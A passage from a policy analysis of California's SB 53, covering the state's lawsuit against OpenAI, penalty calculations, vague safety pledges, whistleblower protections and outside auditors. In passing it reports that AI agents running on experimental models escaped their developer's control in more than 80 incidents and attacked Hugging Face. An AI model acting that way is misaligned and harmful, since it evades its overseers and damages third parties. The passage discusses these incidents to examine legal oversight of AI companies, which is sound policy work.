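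Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". That passage does not name the policies or mention the Preparedness Framework, so it is unclear whether he is accusing OpenAI of breaking its framework. The Unfair Competition Law covers practices that are unlawful under other statutes, so the state might be able to raise a breach of SB 53 in such a case.

The older laws may also suit the state better because they allow more than fines. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, repay improperly obtained money and surrender any profits from the violations. SB 53's section on enforcing frameworks provides only for a civil penalty.

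The state is also asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI organisations it is suing. The total depends heavily on what the court counts. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, according to the complaint. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by both organisations, the penalties would come to:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

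That amount is less than the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. But if the court counted one violation for each of a million misled customers, each organisation could owe $2.5 billion. Orders that restrict how OpenAI tests its models could matter more to the company than the smaller sum.

The investigation has already brought out damaging information. Xinhua reported that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents. The state still considers the company's answers inadequate. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI responded to subpoenas with publicly available information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. A company that can delay or limit disclosure reduces one of the main consequences it faces for a breach.

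The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true. If the state wins, the case may give AI companies a strong reason to describe their current safeguards accurately. A win would be weaker evidence that the law can make them keep a promise to pause, since the state's main accusation concerns what OpenAI said about precautions it was supposed to be taking already.

### Does the law reward vague promises?

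Punishing companies for breaking rules they write themselves gives them a reason to write rules that are easier to follow. In Kaur and colleagues' experiment, data-entry workers likewise set themselves cautious targets when missing a target would reduce their pay.

Anthropic's response to SB 53 is some evidence for the objection. In December 2025, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary, and Anthropic said that policy could go beyond the legal requirements or differ from them. Two months later, Anthropic withdrew its pause promise by changing the voluntary policy.

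Anthropic may have had good reasons to keep two documents. A company should be able to publish goals it may not reach without risking a fine for each one it misses, and a separate voluntary document may even let Anthropic set more ambitious goals. But this means the penalty for breaking a framework probably does not apply to Anthropic's boldest promises.

Despite the separation, SB 53 partly covers the voluntary policy, because it forbids materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, whichever document contains them. A company that publicly claimed to be following its voluntary policy while knowingly breaking it could face a penalty. Announcing that it was abandoning the policy would make a penalty less likely.

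The fine is too small to explain much of the vagueness in safety pledges. Suppose a clear promise would earn a company public trust worth $5 million, and the company thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of breaking the promise. With a fine of $1 million, the expected penalty is only $100,000, so the company should still make the promise. If a breach would also lead to a lawsuit costing $200 million, the expected cost rises to about $20 million, and the company would do better to say something vague.

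Raising the penalty could make companies more careful to keep their promises but less willing to make them. Legislators can reduce this problem by specifying what every framework must contain, so that a company cannot escape a duty by leaving it out. SB 53 specifies the topics a framework must cover but not the standards it must meet. A stricter law could require every framework to state a measurable threshold for each major danger, say what the company will do when a model crosses it, and name the person who can stop a release. Companies could still set the thresholds themselves.

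Even these requirements could become outdated. AEI argues that transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Anthropic's experience partly supports this, since the company found its own thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes SB 53 as a flexible law whose requirements companies can fill in as they work out best practices.

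Stricter laws are also harder to pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the policy institute CSIS, found that the most demanding American bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Companies can obey these modest laws without changing much, so their compliance will be weak evidence of whether the laws work.

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI called for a stronger law, saying that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). A company that plans to spend more on safety has good reason to want its rivals to bear the same cost. OpenAI may also have wanted to look responsible while the state was deciding how to respond to the attack, or to help write rules that it could meet more easily than smaller competitors.

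### Who would notice a breach?

A fine has no effect if nobody discovers the violation. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief by an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, points out that the law provides no systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks. The state has to rely on press reports, tips from employees and its own suspicions.

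SB 53 makes tips from employees more likely. Companies may not retaliate against employees who reasonably believe that their employer has broken the law and report it to the attorney general, and they must provide an anonymous internal channel for concerns. But these protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees who notice a breach would have to rely on California's general whistleblower protections.

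Better checks would increase the expected penalty even if the maximum fine stayed the same. Suppose the state has a one-in-four chance of learning of a breach and, if it does, a one-in-four chance of proving it. The expected cost of a $1 million fine is then $62,500. If both chances rose to three in four, it would be $562,500, nine times as much. That is still less than five minutes of Anthropic's revenue, but the same checks would also increase the risk of lawsuits, lost trust and embarrassing disclosures.

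*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie report on putting SB 53 into practice, says the law lets companies design their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. It recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems and make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. It also wants the state to make some choices early, including how detailed frameworks should be. A more detailed framework would tell inspectors what to look for and give companies less room to dispute the inspectors' findings.

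A California bill, the Assure Act, would go further by placing outside safety auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, 2026). It would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, so rules that take effect mainly at release would have come too late.

Auditors with access to internal records could find breaches that outsiders would never see. But if they could check a company only against its own vague framework, their audits could be as ineffective as the chemical industry's.
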